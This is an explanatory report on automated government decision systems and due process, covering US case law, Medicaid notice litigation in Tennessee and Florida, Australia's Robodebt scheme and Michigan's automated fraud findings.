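# The automated administrative state and due process: what the research shows

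## What does due process require, and what counts as an automated decision?

The automated administrative state is government that relies on software to decide individual cases, or to supply the score, flag or draft on which an official bases a decision. Agencies use such software to award benefits, assess taxes, collect fines and choose whom to investigate. Due process is the government's legal duty to follow fair procedures before it takes away a person's liberty, property or a benefit the person has a right to. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment imposes this duty on the federal government and the Fourteenth imposes it on the states. Its core requirements are a chance to be heard and notice, which is a statement of what the agency will do, why, and how to dispute it. Other countries provide similar protection in other ways. Dutch law, for example, requires agencies to run an objection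 procedure for citizens who disagree with a decision.

American judges worked out the main principles of due process between 1908 and 1976, when they had in mind agencies where a person opened the file, applied the rule and signed the letter.

### Rules for everyone, decisions about one person

The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the 1946 statute that governs US federal agencies, defines rulemaking as the process of formulating, amending or repealing a rule, and adjudication as the process of formulating an order, which disposes of a particular matter. An agency is making a rule when it sets the income limit for food stamps, and adjudicating when it ends one family's food stamps because their income is over the limit.

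Due process requires different procedures for decisions about particular people than for general rules, a distinction that goes back to two Denver tax disputes. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged certain property owners a special tax based on facts specific to each of them, and the Supreme Court held that due process protected those owners individually. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), taxpayers objected to an increase that applied equally across the city, and they lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that government cannot hear every person before it adopts a general rule, and that citizens protect themselves through their power over the people who make it.

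The legal scholar Danielle Citron observed in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that hearings and rulemaking each make up for what the other lacks. A hearing lets a person argue the facts of their own case, but the public has no part in it, and an officer with a thousand cases cannot reconsider the policy in each one. Rulemaking lets anyone comment and settles the policy once, but it does not examine individual circumstances. For example, when Citron wrote, food stamp law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that led to further exceptions. A woman cut off after three months could not argue at her hearing that the limit was too short, but she could argue that an exception covered her. Either argument depends on the agency clearly stating its reasons.

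### A hearing before the money stops

The Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is the leading case on what an agency owes the individual. Twenty New York City residents on welfare sued because officials had cut off their aid or were about to. When they filed, the city did not have to give them notice or a hearing before ending aid. The city then adopted a procedure in which a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed those doubts with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that aid should end, the recipient got a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review on paper. A full hearing came only after payments had stopped, and the state conceded that it missed its own deadlines for holding one.

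The Court accepted the letter and declined to say that seven days' notice was always too short. But it found the procedure unconstitutional because recipients could not appear and speak before the official who decided their case, or question the witnesses against them. The majority reasoned that people who qualify for welfare under a statute are entitled to it, and that someone wrongly cut off loses the means to live while waiting for the later hearing. It considered written statements an inadequate substitute for speaking in person because most recipients could not write effectively, and a writer cannot adjust the argument to what the official seems to find important. The majority also thought relying on the caseworker to speak for the recipient was unsafe, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts behind the charge.

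Before stopping payments, an agency had to give timely notice with detailed reasons, hear the recipient's evidence in person, and allow cross-examination. It also had to let the recipient bring a lawyer, though it did not have to pay for one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to give reasons based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing.

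New York argued that all this would cost too much. The majority conceded that hearings cost money and that the state would probably never recover what it paid ineligible people in the meantime, but held that the recipient's need outweighed these costs. Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that government would have to keep paying money it did not owe and that no one could tell from a balance struck by judges "what tomorrow's balance will be".

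### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

Six years later the balance tipped the other way. A worker named Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency read reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that he was no longer disabled, and told him so by letter; he replied in writing, and his benefits ended that July. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints, the Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing before the cut-off. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due:

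- the private interest, or how much the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the present procedure takes the benefit away wrongly, and how far an extra safeguard would lower that risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would use up.

The Mathews test can be read as a comparison between a safeguard's expected benefit and its cost. Let Δp be the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of a wrongful cut-off, L the loss from a wrongful cut-off, and C the safeguard's cost per case. On this reading, due process requires the safeguard when Δp × L is greater than C. In an invented example, a hearing costs $200 per case and lowers the probability of a wrongful cut-off from 6% to 2%. If someone has nothing else to live on and would lose $10,000, the expected benefit is 0.04 × $10,000, or $400, so the agency must hold the hearing. If someone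 has savings and would lose $3,000, the expected benefit is $120, so the agency doesn't have to hold one.

The justices thought that both L and Δp were smaller for disability benefits than for welfare. They reasoned that L was smaller because disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so a worker who loses them may have other income or may turn to welfare. They admitted that the hardship could still be serious, since a final decision took more than a year. They thought Δp was smaller because doctors' reports settle most cases, and an official can judge a medical report on paper more easily than a witness's honesty. The agency still had to give Eldridge its tentative reasons, open his file to him, let him reply, and hold a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won.

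Nobody put real numbers into the test, and the opinion shows how hard that would have been. The parties offered error rates for the same program that ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%. The low figure was an overall reversal rate, while the high one covered only reconsideration decisions that people had appealed. Neither measures error, because people who never appeal cannot win a reversal, however wrong the decision, and some who did appeal won on new evidence. The Court called such statistics relevant but not controlling, and gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who ran the program. It also held that the risk of error is judged across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a procedure can pass the test even if it decides a small group of people's cases wrongly every time.

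Agencies extended the *Goldberg* hearing to food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other programs, and Parkin (2012), in *Adaptable Due Process*, found those hearings almost identical to those of the 1970s. But a test that weighs cost can produce a different result when technology changes the cost. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld New York's procedure for freezing debtors' bank accounts, even where an account held only welfare money that creditors could not lawfully take. By 2005 government was paying many benefits by electronic deposit, with identifying tags, so banks could spot protected money at almost no cost. A federal district judge weighed the factors again and found the old procedure inadequate. Three years earlier, another judge in the same courthouse had heard nearly the same argument and followed the 1985 precedent.

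### From the caseworker to the system designer

The *Goldberg* hearing brings a recipient face to face with an official who can be persuaded. In 1980, the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. He argued that their routines and shortcuts in effect become the policy. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced what happened to these employees in two Dutch agencies.

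One agency paid student grants. At first its officials knew most of their applicants, telephoned them to check on them, and decided almost as they liked. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store data and print decisions. But to automate one step it had to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, clerks only typed in forms, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. When applicants began to enter their own data, the clerks' jobs started to disappear. The result is a system-level bureaucracy,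 in which staff build and link the systems, run the help desk and handle complaints, but no one handles ordinary cases.

The other agency collected traffic fines. Before 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the penalty, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. Afterwards a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine. Under the new law, a driver could no longer get a lower fine by showing that a road sign had been missing.

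Discretion remained in both agencies, because someone has to decide what a vague term in a statute means before a computer can apply it. The designers and legal staff who decide this make policy for every later case. In the student grants system, they coded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and a court rejected it. Such a choice works like a rule, though the public had no chance to comment on it. Automation also had benefits, since software cannot be influenced by seeing who came by car. The account fits large agencies that apply if/then law to thousands of similar files, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether it extends to teaching, nursing or policing.

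### Three kinds of system

Coded eligibility rules apply fixed conditions to a person's data, as in Dutch child benefit. When a municipality registers a birth, it sends the data to the Social Insurance Bank, whose software prepares an application for the parents to check and then usually decides it. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that the computer made 77% of these decisions in 2014. Anyone can in principle trace such a decision back to a rule, but the software had grown by additions over many years, and even the IT experts could not isolate the rules in it.

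A predictive risk score uses past data to estimate how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome, such as fraud. Officials may see the score itself or only a flag on high-scoring cases. Dutch tax, social security and municipal bodies used flags in a network called System Risk Indication. When one of them requested an analysis, a national agency linked encrypted files from several bodies, and the social affairs ministry passed on the cases of heightened risk for further inquiry. Such a flag gives officials a reason to look at someone but does not establish that the person broke any rule, so the person may have nothing definite to rebut.

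Generative AI produces new text in response to an instruction, and US federal agencies have adopted it quickly. An agency might use it to summarize a long medical file for the official who decides a disability claim. The official still signs the decision but may have read only the summary. If the summary omits something, no one can tell from the official's stated reasons.

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision or supplies a score, flag or draft on which such a decision is based. A definition limited to decisions made without any human would leave out most of these systems. In the Netherlands, according to Zouridis and colleagues, software settled some 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Tax officials handled the rest only because coded fraud-risk rules had picked out those returns.

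### The steps of contesting a decision

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision and its grounds, challenge it and have it corrected. It is a chain of five steps:

1. The person learns that the agency has decided.
2. The person learns the reason, in enough detail to dispute it.
3. The person reaches someone with the power to change the decision.
4. The person wins, and the agency puts the case right.
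5. The agency corrects the same error for everyone else it affected.

Losses compound from step to step. If a fault wrongly ends benefits for 1,000 people, and four in five of those who reach each of the first four steps get past it, about 410 recover their benefits (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). The other 590 do not, even though no single step looks especially hard. Real steps can be harder. The Dutch collection agency at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice because it did not want the public to call. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court quoted a statement that an appeal takes a "degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have".

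The *Goldberg* safeguards protect the individual's own case but do little for anyone else's. The Court even excused agencies from writing a full opinion at the hearing before benefits are cut off, because an opinion would mainly serve court review and guide future decisions. This limit matters little when a caseworker has misjudged one family. If the mistake is in the software, everyone with the same facts gets the same wrong result, and one person's successful challenge does not correct the code. Errors can also spread between agencies. The Dutch tax authority's figure for a citizen's income goes into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested benefits. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff could not delete a decision code after the agency had withdrawn the decision and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

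### Who does the research

Administrative lawyers such as Citron use statutes, judgments and government audits to work out which procedures the law requires. Ethnographers and other social scientists watch and interview the people who use the systems. They have found, for instance, that Dutch inspectors behaved strategically to keep some of the discretion that software was meant to remove. Computer scientists test systems for error and bias, if an agency gives them the data or code. Legal aid litigators represent the people affected and can force agencies to hand over internal documents. Some people do more than one of these jobs. Parkin, a law professor, also represented the plaintiffs in the 2005 bank account case. Litigators mostly meet people who have already had a problem and managed to find a lawyer, so their cases are better evidence of how a system fails than of how often it fails.

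## How does software make a benefits decision hard to contest?

Citron's *Technological Due Process* describes how people lose the ability to contest a decision when an agency uses software to make it. Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which determined who in the state received Medicaid, food stamps and other aid. We can check her account against later court cases in Idaho, Arkansas, Tennessee and Florida, because the plaintiffs' lawyers could make officials explain how the systems worked.

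### From the rule to the hearing

Programmers can introduce errors when they turn a legal rule into code. Citron argued that they are tempted to simplify, since yes-or-no questions are easier to code than exceptions to exceptions. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. Another ended food stamps for people with past drug problems, against state law. Other errors gave benefits to people who were not eligible, such as food stamps for college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. The state had tested the system in a few counties for only 20 days. Correcting the cancer rule took two years, even though a newspaper had reported the problem. Caseworkers entered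 fictitious data to get the right result, and officials issued almost 6,000 pages of instructions for working around the errors.

A benefits decision is hard to contest when the letter announcing it leaves out the reason. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months of 2005. Caseworkers could not always help, because the designers of the Colorado and Texas systems had left out audit trails, which record the facts and rules behind each decision. Citron imagined a woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Homeless people can get more food stamps, but the system does not classify her as homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded anyone who stays with relatives. The result may also depend on whether the caseworker marked her as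 a "beggar", a question that was in the real Colorado software although no law required it. Without knowing the reason, she cannot tell whether to bring evidence about her sister's home or dispute the rule.

If a claimant gets a hearing, the officer may presume that the computer is right. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Courts disqualify hearing officers who have a personal stake in a case, but not those who trust computers too much. Citron's evidence is indirect, because it comes from research on people who operate other automated systems, such as flight crews, and from caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas who signed off on large numbers of wrong decisions. Those caseworkers may have trusted the computer, but they may also have lacked the time or information to check it.

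Finally, rules made in code do not go through public comment. Citron argued that a coding mistake applied in hundreds of thousands of cases is legally a new rule, whatever the agency intended. She pointed to a federal appeals court that had treated a policy statement as a rule because the agency followed it in about 292 of 300 cases. But agencies did not publish their code, and the companies that wrote it usually kept it secret. Her argument is more convincing where the law leaves a choice open, such as how to divide limited care hours among disabled people, than where the code contradicts a statute. In that case the agency is breaking the law, and public comment would not make the error lawful.

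### Why no single appeal justifies an audit

A claimant could try to overcome the hearing officer's trust in the computer by having an expert examine the code. Citron expected the Mathews test to rule this out, because it would compare the whole cost of the examination with the benefit to one person. An ordinary hearing costs about the same each time, but examining the code is a large one-time expense, and correcting any error it finds benefits every later case at almost no extra cost.

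In an invented example, software decides 100,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, and each error costs someone $3,000. An audit of the code would cost $2 million. If a claimant asks for one at her own hearing, it could recover at most $3,000 for her, and the expected benefit is only $150 (0.05 × $3,000) before anyone knows whether her decision is wrong. But the 5,000 errors together cost $15 million, so the audit would pay for itself if it corrected 667 of them, fewer than one in seven. If 200 people instead appeal individually and win, they recover $600,000, and 4,800 errors worth $14.4 million remain uncorrected.

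This calculation assumes that the errors have a common cause in the code. If caseworkers made the 5,000 errors by mistyping people's wages, an audit of the software might find nothing to correct. The calculation also assumes that a court will consider people other than the one bringing the case. Judges can do so under *Mathews*, which requires them to consider the generality of cases. A class action makes this easier by putting the whole group before the court, and the plaintiffs in Idaho, Tennessee and Florida all sued as a class. Citron's objection therefore applies mainly to the ordinary hearing, where one person disputes one decision.

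### Formulas that set hours and budgets

Idaho's Medicaid program gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for the support they need to live outside an institution. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and a formula the state called its "budget tool" used that record to calculate the budget. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply. Letters to participants gave the new amount but didn't explain the reduction. When participants asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued.

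The first problem was that the notices gave no reason for the decisions, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order about the notices. Once the lawyers had the formula, they could show that the state had built it on flawed data and did not regularly check its results. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal district judge held that the tool itself violated due process. He ordered the state to test it regularly, improve its notices and make sure participants had help with appeals. The parties later settled, and the state agreed to develop a new method. No participant could have uncovered the bad data at an individual hearing, so the case supports Citron's argument about cost.

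Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited elderly and disabled people and used professional judgment to recommend how many hours of home care each should receive. The state then switched to a system in which the nurse filled in a questionnaire and an algorithm sorted the person into a group with a set number of hours. Some people lost many hours of care although their health had not improved, and the nurses could not override the result. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order blocking the new method because the department's public notice of the rule change had not mentioned the algorithm. A trial judge made the order permanent in 2018. The litigation also exposed a coding error that affected people with cerebral palsy.

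*Ledgerwood* is the clearest support for Citron's claim about public comment, but the victory is limited. An agency that loses on this ground can give proper notice of the same formula, read the comments and adopt it.

### Tennessee's missing categories

Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. A person can qualify under any of dozens of categories, so before ending someone's coverage, the state has to check whether another category applies. TennCare introduced new eligibility software in March 2019. After a five-day trial in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee concluded in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that programming errors and design defects had kept the software from consistently considering every category. The software failed to use information that TennCare already had, and it missed some categories for people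 with disabilities.

The letters made this error almost impossible to notice by assuring people that TennCare had considered every basis for eligibility. They cited a 95-page set of regulations as legal support. They didn't mention that someone cut off for not returning documents could send them within 90 days and have the case reconsidered, or that someone with a good reason for missing a requirement could ask for an exception.

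Even when people appealed, TennCare held a hearing only if it thought the appeal raised a "valid factual dispute". It also refused hearings and exceptions to people whose excuse was that the letter had never arrived. The judge held that both policies violated due process. Neither policy depended on software, but both protected the software's errors from review. If the software had failed to consider a woman for a disability category, she might not dispute any of the facts in her file, and so would never reach an official who could notice the omission.

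The plaintiffs did not win everything. They failed to prove, for example, that TennCare had no system for accommodating people with disabilities. They had asked for coverage to resume until the state properly rechecked each person's eligibility. The August 2024 ruling settled whether TennCare had broken the law, but the judge had left for later the question of whether the state could afford an injunction.

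### The calculation that Florida deleted

Florida rechecked the Medicaid eligibility of more than four million people between April 2023 and March 2024, after a pandemic rule that had kept people enrolled came to an end. It used 28 linked applications built around a mainframe from 1991. Judge Marcia Morales Howard described the process in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), her ruling in *Chianne D. v. Harris*:

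1. A caseworker checks the person's data, and the mainframe compares the household's income with the limit.
2. If the income is too high, the caseworker sees that the person has failed and presses Enter.
3. The mainframe tests the person for a different program, Medically Needy, which pays only after someone has run up a certain amount of medical bills that month. As it does so, it deletes the failed Medicaid calculation and the code for "income too high".
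4. The caseworker closes the old coverage and has to enter a reason code by hand.
5. Overnight, other software converts the code into stock text and puts it in a letter.

A state official with 38 years' experience mistakenly testified that the mainframe supplied the income code automatically. Some caseworkers entered a code that told people they were still eligible for Medicaid in a different coverage group, which the department's guidance allowed for people moving to Medically Needy. People who are told they are still eligible have little reason to appeal. The lead plaintiff, Chianne D., has a young daughter with cystic fibrosis. The reason given in the termination section of her letter was that the family was receiving the same type of assistance from another program, and the statute cited was about cash aid.

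The software also merged all the decisions about a household into one letter. Several sections could be headed "Medicaid" and cover different eligibility categories without naming them, so the same child could appear as ineligible in one and eligible in another. No letter gave the income, household size or income limit that the department had used, all of which a family needs to spot a mistake. One couple with a large family learned only after hiring lawyers that the department had probably left some family members out of its household count, which lowers the income limit. The department later ended their one-year-old's coverage again because of the same error.

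The state argued that the letters were only part of the notice it gave, along with its call center, online accounts and published policies. The Florida Agency for Health Care Administration's *Defendants’ Trial Brief* framed the constitutional question as whether notice was reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to inform people and let them object. *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), a summary from one of the organizations that brought the suit, reports that the call center blocked 54% of calls and that waits often exceeded an hour. The online accounts held no more information than the letters. The judge wrote that she could follow the state's public table of income limits only after hearing extensive testimony about it.

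The state also described the wrongful terminations discussed at trial as four cases out of four million. Like the reversal rates in *Mathews*, that ratio leaves out wrong decisions that nobody challenged. The judge concluded that the risk of error was significant, but she inferred this from how the process worked, not from a measured error rate. Many of the weak points she listed were human errors, such as a caseworker mistyping an income, choosing the wrong pay period or overlooking deductions. An audit of the code would have missed these errors, but the family could catch them if the letter included the relevant figures.

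Small changes in wording may also affect how many people appeal. The letters used to warn that anyone who lost a hearing would have to repay benefits, which was not the state's Medicaid policy. In April 2024 the department corrected the warning and added instructions for requesting a faster appeal in urgent cases. Requests for faster appeals rose from one or two a month to as many as ten a week. The numbers are small, and nobody reported how many appeals succeeded, but the rise suggests that people with urgent needs had not known to ask for a faster appeal.

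### Software, wording and policy

If clerks had done the work by hand under the same instructions, TennCare's skipped categories, Florida's deleted calculation and the Arkansas coding error would not have occurred, so these are faults of software. Idaho's formula would have given the same bad budgets on paper. The fault was in its data and the lack of testing, though software made the formula easy to apply to everyone.

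The 95-page citation, the repayment warning and the vague reason texts are drafting faults, and such faults predate these systems. Citron cites a 1974 ruling in which a federal appeals court rejected notices that did not tell people why their benefits were going down. Software makes bad drafting harder to correct. Florida printed about 100,000 notices a day from templates it had created in 2009, and a caseworker who saw that a stock reason was misleading could pick another code but could not rewrite the text.

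TennCare's limits on hearings, Idaho's secrecy and Florida's guidance on reason codes were policy choices that officials could have reversed without changing the software. Citron's account starts with the programmer, but in Tennessee and Florida much of the damage came from managers' decisions about letters and appeals. The cases support her claims about altered rules, missing reasons and hidden rulemaking. They provide little evidence on whether hearing officers defer to computers, because the plaintiffs' main difficulty was getting a useful hearing at all.

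### How long the repair took

At trial in July 2024, Florida argued that it could not quickly fix the letters. It was replacing the whole system over six years, at an estimated cost of $183 million, and had scheduled the eligibility notices for the sixth year because they draw on data from other parts of the system. The project was then entering its third year, so families might have had to wait until about 2028.

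Two facts already suggested that the state could do some of the work sooner. The mainframe deleted the calculation but kept the data behind it. In August 2024, weeks after the trial, the department also changed the software to keep the income code after the switch to Medically Needy.

In January 2026 Judge Howard ruled that the letters violated due process. Until the state fixed them, it could not end the coverage of children, parents or pregnant women in this part of Medicaid for having too much income. New letters had to state clearly whose coverage was ending and give the household size, countable income, eligibility category and income limit. Delay in fixing the letters had previously harmed families, but now it meant the state had to keep covering people it believed to be ineligible. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, refused to suspend the ruling during the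 appeal, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case*. The state had fixed the letters by early July, after only months of work, Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices*.

The state continued its appeal. At the hearing in August, Judge Adalberto Jordan said, "This is pretty bad" (Sexton, 2026, *Judges grill DeSantis administration attorney over Medicaid termination letters*). On 4 November 2026, the court upheld both the ruling and the injunction. The state had violated the rights of hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida’s Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (Venkatasubban, 2026).

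Better letters protect people whose coverage the state wants to end later. For people who had already lost coverage, the judge ordered the state to send a new notice explaining how to request a hearing, get coverage back while waiting for one, and seek payment of old medical bills. Because federal courts generally cannot order a state to pay past benefits, a mother wrongly cut off in 2023 still has to receive the new letter, request a hearing and win.

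## What happened when governments automated debts and accusations of fraud?

Florida and Tennessee used software to stop paying benefits. Other agencies have used it to demand money back or accuse people of fraud, which leaves people with more to disprove. Someone who loses Medicaid has to show that they qualify now, while someone who gets a debt notice may have to show what they earned in a particular fortnight five years ago.

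### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian income support depends on what recipients earn each fortnight, which they report themselves. For years the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the yearly figures that employers gave the tax office. A mismatch does not prove an overpayment, so compliance officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files by hand each year. They contacted the recipient first and, if that did not resolve the mismatch, asked the employer for details.

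In 2015 the department began replacing this work with the scheme that became known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later established how it worked, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the overview of its findings. The department planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. It sent people their employer's figure and told them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, could not disprove the figure or agreed with it, software applied income averaging, dividing the figure equally among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. Wherever the average was more than a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the software raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

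Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the 13 fortnights they spend on benefits. They were entitled to the full benefit and owe nothing. But the software averages their A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and assigns A$1,000 to each. Under an invented benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, an income of A$1,000 would cut the payment by A$400. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,200 in total, and the penalty raises the bill to A$5,720.

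Income averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But the law professor Terry Carney writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that the departments already held data showing that recipients' incomes were not that steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar, warned about the mistake in 2017. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

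A false debt was hard to disprove. The department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts people no longer checked, and it deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but now asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. It did not warn people who confirmed that the yearly total was correct, as the letter instructed, that the software would then average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

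Officials could have made the same mistake by hand, and had occasionally used averaging before, often with the recipient's agreement. Automation let them apply it to everyone. The old process reviewed about 20,000 files a year, while the new one sent 20,000 letters a week from September 2016. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Jonathan Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them. Carney's count is higher, at 794,000 debts against 526,000 people.

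### Warnings the department could ignore

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal going to Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed this. Changing the law would have meant asking Parliament to rewrite people's past entitlements.

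The damage was public by the end of 2016. Newspapers reported that some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining the averaging error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, opened an investigation. The Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for the 2014 advice, senior officials handed it over and falsely said the process had since changed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited that report against critics for the next two years.

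Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Emilios Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reported that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging and about 114 accepting it in the circumstances of the case. Carney, then a tribunal member, made one of the 431 decisions in March 2017, ruling that averaging could not prove a debt. He had asked the department to address specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend, and its submission did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

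The department neither appealed these rulings nor followed them. It recalculated the debt of the person who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income, arguing that some tribunal members accepted the method. That argument had some basis, because first-tier rulings did not bind the department in other cases. But the department could have settled the question by appealing to the second tier, and its own lawyers had found no legal error in the rulings. An appeal would also have made the dispute public, because the tribunal published most second-tier decisions and no first-tier ones. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The secretary of the Department of Social Services had a legal duty to have due regard to relevant rulings, but nobody told the secretary about them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran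 internal reviews at the Department of Human Services, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Citron worried that no single hearing would justify an expensive examination of the code. In Australia, a tribunal member who understood the method could find the flaw without seeing any code, because a yearly total does not show what a person earned in a given fortnight. Individual hearings worked for many of the people who had one, but they did not protect the hundreds of thousands who never appealed, and only the department knew how often it was losing.

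In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalized and did not act on it.

### What the government conceded and paid

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. The Department of Human Services recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would stop relying on averaged income alone. The government settled the second case, *Amato*,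 and on 27 November the court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel the debts.

A class action for further compensation settled for A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen, and two claimants sought to reopen the settlement. The new evidence supported a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew or did not care that they were acting unlawfully and would cause harm. The case settled again before any court decided that claim. Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 and thought the misfeasance case was especially strong for the period from 2017 onward, when the scheme's problems were known.

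The second settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. People whose money the government took can choose a fixed A$1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them loss. Anyone can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger payment. Close relatives can claim for psychiatric illness if a false debt contributed materially to a death. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028.

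The scheme was part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily puts the scheme's eventual cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the two settlements and A$1.751 billion in refunded and cancelled debts, so most of it is money that the government had no right to demand.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings on 11 March 2026 (NACC, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four of corruption.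 It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Separately, 16 people faced referral to the public service's disciplinary body, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

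In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people had committed fraud. In a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that the software spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly income, and treated the resulting mismatches as suspicious. They said it then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and automatically found fraud if no answer came within ten days. But fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire shows intent.

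The state reviewed the results and acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings that no person had checked were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. That rate does not apply to all of the system's findings. By early 2017, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings made between October 2013 and August 2015 were false, and it was still reviewing others. Some findings concerned claims from as far back as 2007 because the agency had also run the software on six years of old files.

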